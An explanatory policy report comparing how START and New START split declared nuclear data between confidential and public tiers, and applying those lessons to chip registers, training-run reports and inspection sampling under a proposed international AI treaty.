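# Dividing AI treaty declarations between confidential and public tiers

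## What did START and New START keep private, and what did they release?

If states agree to limit or monitor advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they will have to tell one another about their data centers, chips and models, and decide how much of that information to make public. The United States and Russia have made that decision twice for nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991, and it expired in December 2009. They signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on February 5, 2011. Both treaties capped long-range nuclear forces: land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs), heavy bombers and their warheads.

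Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a successor had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained about the delay. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

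### The basic terms

A declaration is a state's formal statement, under a treaty, of what it holds or does. Others may then check it as part of verification, which the US Congressional Research Service, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), defines as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Analysts sort the evidence, some of which stays ambiguous, and leaders then judge whether it amounts to a violation, a step the research service treats as political.

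Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching from outside, such as satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. Washington and Moscow would run these systems with or without a treaty. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges and on-site inspections, which require agreement. One government declares how many missiles are at a base, and the other checks the number against its satellite images and occasionally sends inspectors to count.

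An aggregate is a total over many sites or items that does not list them separately. "Confidential tier" here means declared data that only the treaty parties or a treaty's technical body may see, and "public tier" means declared data that anyone may see. Neither phrase comes from the nuclear treaties.

Declarations about AI would use units and objects of their own:

- An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models.
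- An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which makes it possible to add up different chips.
- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing went into training a model.
- A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model.
- A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things such as hacking or help with weapons.

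Publishing any of this carries two risks. Targeting risk is the chance that declared data helps someone attack, sabotage or break into a site. Proliferation risk is the chance that it helps others obtain dangerous AI capabilities or the chips they depend on.

### Article VII of New START

The first four paragraphs of New START's Article VII set up the treaty's confidential tier of data. Paragraph 1 has the two governments create a shared database, whose categories are listed in a protocol to the treaty. Paragraph 2 requires each government to notify the other when the data change. Paragraph 3 routes these notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a standing communications link between the two capitals. Paragraph 4 lets either side send additional notifications if it thinks this will build confidence.

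The database was detailed, and under Article XI inspectors could visit missile, submarine and bomber bases to confirm the declared number and type of weapons there, and the number of warheads on deployed missiles. The two governments also swapped flight-test data on up to five missile launches a year. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications exchanged in New START's first 11 months, along with 16 American inspections in Russia and 17 Russian inspections in the United States.

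Paragraphs 5, 6 and 7 govern what may leave this channel. It would be natural to expect one line, with secret data on one side and public data on the other. The negotiators drew several, and the result is four classes of data, which run from the most open to the most closed as follows:

1. Either party may publish three aggregates, for both countries, without asking (paragraph 7). They are the number of deployed missiles and bombers, the number of warheads counted on them, and the number of launchers and bombers whether deployed or not.
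2. Each party may publish data about its own strategic forces, alone and at any time (paragraph 5).
3. A party may publish what it has learned about the other side's forces only after both have agreed to this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handles the treaty's day-to-day questions (also paragraph 5).
4. Geographic coordinates, the unique identifiers on individual missiles and bombers, site diagrams, and diagrams of coastlines and waters stay closed unless both parties agree in the same commission to open them (paragraph 6).

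Whether a number can be made public depends on who publishes it as well as on what it describes. For example, Russia could immediately publish the number of missiles of a certain type at one of its bases, but the United States, which received the same figure in the data exchange, could not publish it without Russia's consent.

The three public totals match the three quantities that Article II of New START limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The negotiators kept the underlying data confidential by default. Outsiders could therefore compare each country's declared totals with the limits, but could not check whether the declarations were true.

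Paragraph 7 permits publication, but nothing in Article VII requires it, and for a while in 2011 it was unclear whether either government would publish anything. Rose Gottemoeller, then the American official in charge of arms control and verification, had given an early assurance that aggregate warhead numbers would be public. But at the time of the first exchange, a US official told Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release." The official added that some very general numbers might be released, but not for at least six months. In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen warned that people outside the two governments might end up knowing less than they had under START. The State Department published the totals on June 1, well ahead of the official's estimate.

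The timing of the rules also favored secrecy. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the parties provisionally applied paragraphs 1 to 6 of Article VII, which include the confidentiality rules, before ratification. These rules therefore covered the site diagrams that each side was due to hand over within 45 days of signing. Paragraph 7, which gives the special right to publish both sides' totals, did not apply until the treaty entered into force, ten months after signature.

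### How START did it

START was initially more open. Its database, the Memorandum of Understanding, gave the number, location and type of launchers, missiles, bombers and related facilities, along with the weapons' technical characteristics, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. Article VIII, paragraph 6, of the US State Department's *START Treaty* text gave each party the right to publish all the Memorandum's data on both sides' forces current as of September 1, 1990, including the photographs.

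Washington used the right at once by printing the Memorandum with the treaty. The Memorandum listed 2,500 Soviet missiles and bombers with 10,271 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and 2,246 American ones with 10,563. It also showed that 308 of the Soviet missiles were of the heavy type that most worried American planners, and that Soviet missiles could lift a combined 6,626 metric tons of payload, against 2,361 for American missiles. These figures appear in the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. New START has no public counterpart to the last two.

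The exceptions were coordinates and site diagrams, which the negotiators moved out of the Memorandum into a separate classified agreement at Soviet insistence. The same American analysis describes such information about US facilities as normally unclassified, and it records the understanding that the United States could go on releasing what was already public about its own sites. START's wording left room for this, because its confidentiality rule covered the coordinates and diagrams that a party "received" under the separate agreement. New START's paragraph 6 covers site diagrams "provided by the Parties", with no exception for the party that drew them. Read literally, New START was therefore stricter, since a government needed the other's consent to publish even its own treaty diagrams.

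The right in Article VIII covered only the 1990 snapshot. For later updates and for the stream of notifications, START's parties promised to hold consultations, and these took until May 1994 to produce a rulebook. It became an annex to the treaty's Notification Protocol, which the State Department published as US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). The rulebook starts from a ban, under which neither party may publish what is in a notification unless the annex allows it. It then sorts every kind of notification into one of three lists. In the 2002 version there are 153 kinds, and a count of the lists gives this division:

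| Rule | Kinds of notification | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never, unless the rules change | 24 | Accidental loss of a weapon; identifiers of mobile missiles; notice of a missile flight test |
| After three months | 100 | The six-monthly update of the whole database; new facilities; completed eliminations |
| After three months, unless the party that supplied the information objects | 29 | Departures of mobile missiles from their bases; dispersal exercises; transfers to a third state |

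The three months ran from the end of the activity, so news of an inspection or a dismantled silo came out when it was no longer of operational use. The state that supplied information about movements of mobile missiles could keep it closed for as long as it liked, presumably because a record of past movements helps an adversary guess at future ones. Geographic coordinates, the names and passport numbers of individuals, and the original-language text of the other side's messages stayed closed whatever list the notification was on. Before the parties used a new kind of notification, they had to agree on whether it could be released.

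Unlike START, New START's Article VII has no waiting period after which a party may publish the other side's data, and no list on which silence counts as consent. Under START, most notifications became publishable after three months if a party did nothing, whereas a party to New START can keep its data out of the other's publications indefinitely without acting.

Under START, the two countries published less than the rules allowed. Kristensen writes that they released aggregate numbers twice a year from 1994 to 2009. The annex put the six-monthly update of the Memorandum on the three-month list, so the US government could have published all of it except the coordinates. It did not, because of Russian objections as Kristensen understood it, but it would give an unclassified version to anyone who asked. That version had data on each type of weapon and each facility, which gave specialists nearly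 the same information.

### What six numbers revealed in 2011

The first public release under New START shows what an aggregate gives away and what it hides. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) was a one-page fact sheet with three totals for each country, current as of February 5, 2011, the day the treaty took effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reprinted them alongside the limits:

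| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers ("deployed launchers") | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Readers could immediately see what each country had to cut. The United States was above all three limits, by 182 deployed missiles and bombers, 250 warheads, and 324 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Russia was above only the third limit, by 65. Neither country was in breach, because the limits did not bind until February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect.

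A reader with some outside knowledge could infer much more from the totals, at least for the American side. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, already knew that the United States had 450 deployed land-based missiles and 288 on submarines. Subtracting these from the total of 882 deployed missiles and bombers leaves 144 bombers. The treaty counts one warhead for each deployed bomber, however many it can carry, so 144 of the 1,800 warheads came from this counting rule and the other 1,656 were on missiles, or about 2.2 per missile. Before the release, Kristensen had estimated that the missiles carried 1,652 warheads, four fewer.

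That arithmetic required combining the new totals in the fact sheet with a good deal of information that Washington had declassified about its forces over the years.

The public had less detail about Russia's forces. Kristensen had estimated 534 deployed missiles and bombers, and the official figure was 521. He could tell that his estimate was 13 too high but not which forces he had overcounted. He suggested that some submarines might have gone to sea without a full load, or that the mix of land-based missiles differed slightly from what he had assumed. The last START total, from July 2009, was 630. A fall was expected because Russia was retiring several older types, including the heavy SS-18, but the new format did not show which missiles had gone. Part of the fall may have come from a change in counting rules. START counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, even when it was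 empty, while New START counts the deployed missiles themselves.

The totals did allow one inference about Russia. Kristensen estimated that 76 of the 1,537 warheads were counted for bombers, which left 1,461 on 445 missiles, or about 3.3 each. He took this as rough confirmation of an old suspicion that Russia loaded its missiles to capacity while the United States loaded its own below capacity. The inference is plausible, but it depends on his estimate of which missiles Russia had, because capacity varies by type and the totals don't list missiles by type.

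The totals also leave out everything the treaty did not count. Kristensen estimated that the United States held another 2,290 strategic warheads in reserve and about 760 shorter-range ones, and that Russia had between 3,700 and 5,400 shorter-range warheads in storage. The treaty counted 144 American bombers as 144 weapons, but he estimated that the bomber bases held up to 300. He also thought that fewer than half of the 144 aircraft had a nuclear mission, while the rest were counted because they carried leftover equipment.

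Kristensen called the release a step back from START, and it was less detailed, since the public could no longer see Russia's forces broken down by missile type and base. (The United States later published more about its own forces, as paragraph 5 allowed.) But he acknowledged that the new warhead count was better. START assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, which could be higher than the number actually on board. New START counts the reentry vehicles mounted on each deployed missile, so the most important figure released was closer to the number actually deployed.

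The drawback of the thin format became clear at the next update. Kristensen's *New START Data* reported that as of September 2011 the two countries together had 3,356 warheads on 1,338 missiles and bombers. The February figures add up to 3,337 on 1,403, so delivery systems had fallen by 65 while warheads had risen by 19. Russia had gone back above 1,550 warheads, which was legal because the deadline was more than six years away. The increase could have had a routine explanation, such as new missiles entering service before old ones left. American officials could look for the reason in the database and the notifications, but people outside the two governments had no official way to find out why the number had risen.

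## What would an AI treaty require states to declare, and to whom?

No treaty yet obliges states to declare their AI chips, data centers or training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of one, with commentary on its articles. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is useful even to governments that want much milder limits, because checking any limit on AI would require at least some of the same data.

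### The draft treaty

The draft would ban training runs above a certain size, require approval for medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these methods could let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. The United States and China would run the arrangement through an Executive Council, and both would have to agree to its decisions. A permanent organization, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

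The technical body would receive four kinds of declaration:

- A register of chip clusters. The draft defines a cluster as any connected or co-located set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have to move its clusters into declared facilities and list them, chip by chip, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. It would update the list at least every 90 days.
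- Notices of chip transfers. A state would announce any planned move of AI chips, at home or abroad, 14 days ahead, and the technical body would have to approve it.
- Reports of training runs. Before anyone in its jurisdiction started a run above 10²² FLOP, the state would report it, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.
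- Declarations of workloads. The company or agency operating a cluster might also have to declare what its chips are doing. The technical body could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

Article IV would require the technical body to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, so that both can check it independently. Other members would have no such right under that article, although the council could invite some of them to its deliberations and show them sensitive information for that purpose. If France joined, for example, the United States and China would receive information about a French company's declared training run, but France would have no equivalent right to information about an American or Chinese one.

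Articles I to VII of the AI draft, which create all these declarations, have no clause on publishing them. They neither forbid a state to publish its own register nor require the technical body to release even a total. New START, by contrast, included three paragraphs on who could release what.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for the register support both confidentiality and publication. One is START's separate agreement on coordinates and site diagrams, which was the least public part of that treaty. Another is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties provided inventories of their large warships and tonnage. The text of that treaty names the ships to be scrapped.

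### Owning chips and using them

The register and the transfer notices tell the technical body what computing power a state has. The training reports and workload declarations tell it what people in that state do with it. Checking the two takes different methods, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared models and their outputs came about in the way the operator claims.
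2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
3. Confirm that declared work accounts for all the computing done at known data centers.
4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations.

The third task needs both kinds of declaration, because without the chip register inspectors would have no ceiling to compare the declared work with. Suppose a state registers a data center with 1,000 H100 chips. At half their rated speed, these chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If the declared workloads for that month add up to only 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the missing 0.3 × 10²⁴ would be enough for 30 training runs at the size where the draft's reporting duty begins. The gap may be innocent, since chips sometimes stand idle. Baker and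 colleagues therefore suggest sensors such as power meters, which would give an independent estimate of how much the chips computed.

Checking declared sites will not find undeclared computing, because a state can leave a cluster out of the register and declare everything else accurately. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The draft's threshold of 16 is therefore far below what satellites and power records can reliably reveal. To find small clusters, the technical body would depend on sales records, domestic police work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

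A higher threshold would narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is harder to hide. Scher and colleagues also consider having states declare the largest sites first, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. They worry that the delay would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

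Declaring ownership probably poses less proliferation risk than declaring use. A rival who obtained the register would learn how much computing power a country has and where it is, which raises the risk of targeting, but a full training report would also give the rival the code and data for building the model. Under the draft, states would therefore hand the register to the technical body outright but let its staff see training code and data only under supervision.

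### How well START's categories fit AI

Much of the draft has a counterpart in the nuclear treaties:

| START and New START | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Missile launcher | Chip cluster |
| Unique identifier on a missile | Serial number of a chip |
| Missile, submarine or bomber base | Declared data center |
| Database update every six months | Register update at least every 90 days |
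| Notice that a mobile missile has left its base | Notice of a chip transfer, 14 days ahead |
| Notice of a completed elimination | Certificate that a chip has been destroyed |
| Notice of a missile flight test | Advance report of a training run |

The comparison with missile treaties works best for data centers, which stay in one place as missile bases do, and for serial numbers, which let an inspector check each object against a list. It works less well for training runs, because American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to allow one, whereas the United States and Russia told each other about missile tests but did not need permission to launch.

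Clusters are harder to identify than launchers. A missile silo stays the same between inspections, while a cluster depends on where its chips are and how they are connected. Three servers with eight H100 chips each count as a cluster if they are in the same building, but two such servers, with exactly 16 chips, do not. An owner could take the set below the threshold in an afternoon by moving one server elsewhere and disconnecting it from the others. The draft prohibits splitting clusters to avoid declaring them, but inspectors would have to prove that the owner moved the server for that reason.

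Chips also have civilian uses. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of past inspection regimes published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chip count is therefore weak evidence of compliance. New START limited the warheads it counted, but the AI draft limits training runs, and a state could stay within those limits with a million chips or break them with a few hundred.

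Private companies own most large data centers, so governments would first have to collect the information from them. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States did this through a 1998 law that required American companies to comply. But a company that declares its training code reveals trade secrets, and its interests may differ from those of the government that signed the treaty. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also own clusters above the threshold, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there.

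Taiwan is a further complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join a China-led treaty as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

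Companies add chips within months, so 90-day updates could be out of date soon after they arrive. The threshold would also become outdated, because less computation would be needed to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a cluster of about five H100-equivalents could do after one year what 16 can do now, and after two years fewer than two would be enough. This is one of their reasons for restricting research. A milder treaty without such restrictions would have to either keep lowering its threshold, which would add many more small owners to the register, or accept that the register covers less and less of what matters.

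The most serious mismatch is that START's method of counting objects works for the equipment that makes dangerous AI but much less well for the AI itself. A warhead can be in only one place, and building another takes a factory and scarce material, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. The register would show where the chips are, and the training reports would show which models developers planned to make, but Articles IV to VII require no list of where copies of a model are. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to prevent the use of models that developers have already released openly, and would only stop people from modifying them with large amounts of further training.

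### Another government or a central body?

Under a treaty between the United States and China alone, each government could declare to the other, as under New START. Each side would then get back the same kind of information it gives. But the treaty wouldn't bind other countries, and Scher and colleagues expect that if only these two halted development, the next closest developer would catch up, likely within a couple of years. Direct exchange also becomes unwieldy as membership grows. Twenty states that all swapped data with one another would need 190 exchanges, and the 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would need 18,145.

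Past treaties broadly follow this logic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, whose findings would be harder for governments to dismiss as politically motivated.

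The data only partly support that conclusion. Even multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. The data also describe who carries out inspections, and a different body may receive the declarations. For example, a secretariat could hold the register while member states send their own inspectors.

A central body would also need people who can understand what it receives. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body would need such engineers to judge training code, though not to check chip serial numbers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying first on a monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in cloud use and voluntary data feeds, with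 inspections when something looks wrong. They do not discuss whether the public should see any of this data.

Scher and colleagues combine the two models by having all members declare to a central body while the two strongest members keep their own means of checking. This combination has little precedent. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. The arrangement would probably suit the United States and China, since neither is likely to trust an international staff to make the final judgment. Other governments would have more reason to object, because they would disclose as much as those two but see less.

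The most sensitive declarations might be able to go to a computing cluster instead of a person. Baker and colleagues describe small clusters that both sides could physically secure and trust. An operator's code and data would go into such a cluster, which would run the agreed checks and release only the result. Many of the technologies this requires had yet to be built or thoroughly tested when they wrote in July 2025, so a treaty signed soon would still depend mainly on people and documents.

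### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round was planned for November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

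The incident channel somewhat resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carried New START's notifications. But those centers worked from agreed lists of what each side had to report, and the U.S. and China had announced nothing comparable for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

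In November the plans became slightly more specific. The two governments would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could be a step towards declarations, because governments can compare test results only if they test in similar ways, but it does not commit either government to hand over its results.

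After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no exchange of data on chips, data centers or training runs. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. Such controls give Beijing a reason to avoid a detailed register of its chips, because it could show Washington which restricted ones had reached China anyway.

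## What does each tier contribute to verification and to public trust?

To decide whether a declared fact belongs in the confidential or the public tier, negotiators would have to weigh what its release does for checking and for trust against the harm it could do. Four tests cover most of this. Targeting risk and proliferation risk measure the harm, meaning help for attackers and help for those seeking dangerous AI or its chips. The other two measure the benefit:

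- Verification value is how much a release raises the chance that someone able to act on it detects a false declaration or a breach of the limits.
- Public reassurance is how far a release gives people outside the exchange, including other governments, good reason to believe that the parties are keeping to the limits.

A false figure might also calm people, but it would not count as public reassurance in this sense because it gives them no good reason to be calm.

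All four tests measure what a release adds to what its readers already know. If a company has announced the address of its new data center, a treaty list that repeats the address adds almost no targeting risk or verification value. Readers differ in what they already know. A government with spy satellites may have spent years photographing a site that a criminal group has never heard of. A number that looks harmless may also let readers calculate another, as the American totals of 2011 did with the number of deployed bombers.

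### How a detailed list exposes cheating

Suppose a state declares that a data center at a certain address holds 8,000 AI chips. The other parties can compare this with satellite images of the building's power supply and cooling equipment, ask people who have worked there, or send inspectors to count the chips. Any of these checks could contradict the entry. If the state declares only that it has two million chips nationwide, the declaration gives inspectors no site to check. Even if they counted 30,000 chips in one building, they couldn't tell whether the total was true. To prove it too low, they would have to find more than two million chips.

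The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped the United States and Russia at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. Each government declared only a total, and neither could confirm the other's, according to the Congressional Research Service. START's inspections were still running but did not solve this problem, because the Moscow Treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited.

Under New START, each government declared how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors could then choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to see how many there were. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) reports that American inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and had 35 Russian facilities to cover.

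A detailed list also makes hidden equipment easier to recognize. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single sighting is clear evidence of a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, a photograph of one missile is not evidence of a violation, since it may be one of the 500. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, propose tagging every permitted item under a planned European treaty that might limit more than 140,000 pieces of military equipment. Any untagged item would then be illegal, however many tagged items its owner has. A register of chip serial numbers would have the same effect. An inspector who found 200 unregistered chips in a warehouse would have evidence of a violation without knowing the national total.

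Informants could also contradict an entry. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their main layers of verification, partly because neither requires new technology. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are. Confidentiality makes informing somewhat harder. If the entry is secret, a technician who knows that a hall holds 12,000 chips cannot tell that the government declared 8,000, and would have to report the number without knowing that it mattered.

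### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Inspectors do not need to visit every site, because a random sample may catch a cheat. Let N be the number of declared sites, k the number with false entries and m the number that inspectors visit. The chance that they visit at least one of the false ones is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visited site happens to be an honest one. With 100 declared sites, 5 false entries and 10 visits, it comes to

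(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so the inspectors have about a 42 percent chance of catching at least one false entry. More visits raise the chance, with the other two numbers unchanged:

| Sites visited | Chance of visiting at least one of the 5 false sites |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 45 | 95% |

Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection. If inspectors drew a new sample of ten sites each year and the state left its five false entries in place, they would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one within three years.

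*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) gives a similar figure for a real inspection problem, finding nuclear weapons hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would give a 37 percent chance of finding at least one of five hidden warheads. The chance would be 41 percent if the instruments never missed a warhead they were pointed at.

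The chance of catching a false entry depends heavily on how many there are. If only one of 100 sites has a false entry, visiting 10 sites has just a 10 percent chance of catching it. Large-scale cheating is much easier to catch, even with a tiny sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests testing one in every thousand newly made AI chips that carry a built-in security device. If someone had tampered with 1,000 of these chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

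Someone therefore has to decide how much cheating is enough to matter. The IAEA plans its samples around the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material, as its staff members Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The equivalent for AI might be enough hidden chips for a prohibited training run. If one large data center could hold that many, inspectors would have to plan to detect a single false entry, and ten visits a year would be far too few.

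The formula assumes that the state cannot predict which sites will be chosen and that inspectors recognize a false entry when they see one. It also covers only the sites on the list. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use the same formula for audits of private datasets in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, and they warn that a sample cannot show that nothing is missing from the list. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. None of the weapons programs involved produced a weapon, but Iraq's came close.

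### The trade-off between transparency and security

If detailed data is so useful, why don't states simply hand over all of it? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that data good enough to verify an agreement may also weaken the state that provides it. They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The state will keep to the agreement only if

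δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival could offer for compliance, which the state would lose if caught. W is what the state can expect once newly armed, V is what it can expect as punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the state could lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could gain. The 42 percent in the sampling example is a rough estimate of τ for one year of inspections.

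Under the inequality, the minimum level of monitoring rises with the temptation to cheat. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made a similar point when he defended the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification. He told the Senate that neither country had an interest in evading limits that matched its existing plans. An AI treaty that stopped companies from building models they badly wanted to build would need much closer monitoring.

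There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which a rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement, because monitoring can show it where the monitored state is weak. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum.

Iraq is their clearest example of a failure. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein's regime. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that both guarded him and was responsible for hiding the weapons programs. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

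Talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles went better. American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, until Washington realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators settled for access to far fewer places. At the missile plant open to inspection, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

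These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, because Coe and Vaynman selected them.

Dividing the data into two tiers eases the trade-off between verification and security only for threats from outside the treaty. The other parties need a data center's address to check it. Sharing the address with them confidentially keeps it from terrorists, criminals and states outside the treaty, which removes much of the targeting risk while barely hindering verification. But this doesn't protect a data center from a rival that has joined the treaty. In a treaty between the United States and China, China would be entitled to the addresses of American data centers, and it is the government best able to sabotage them.

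A state can protect itself from its rival only by limiting what goes into the confidential tier or who handles it. A neutral inspectorate could look at everything and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and that a state may fear its rival will infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq.

Software could do some of the verification without exposing confidential data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code they had jointly inspected on private data, without showing the data to one another. Harack thinks existing technology of this kind is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

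The trade-off may be fairly mild for some data. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Coe and Vaynman expect less danger where private companies own the sites and much is already public, and more where the military runs them. By that reasoning, a commercial data center in the United States would be easier to open to inspectors than a Chinese military one.

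### What publication adds

The confidential tier alone can support most verification, so the public tier matters mainly for people without access to the confidential declarations. Independent analysts, for example, can compare published entries with satellite photographs, company documents and local news, and may notice something that government analysts missed. There is some precedent in the 1920s and 1930s, when governments monitored each other's battleship construction through spies and press reports, without inspections, according to Coe and Vaynman. Battleships were huge and took years to build, often in the open. AI data centers are also large, but a photograph of the roof does not show what the chips are computing, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as a supplement to stronger methods.

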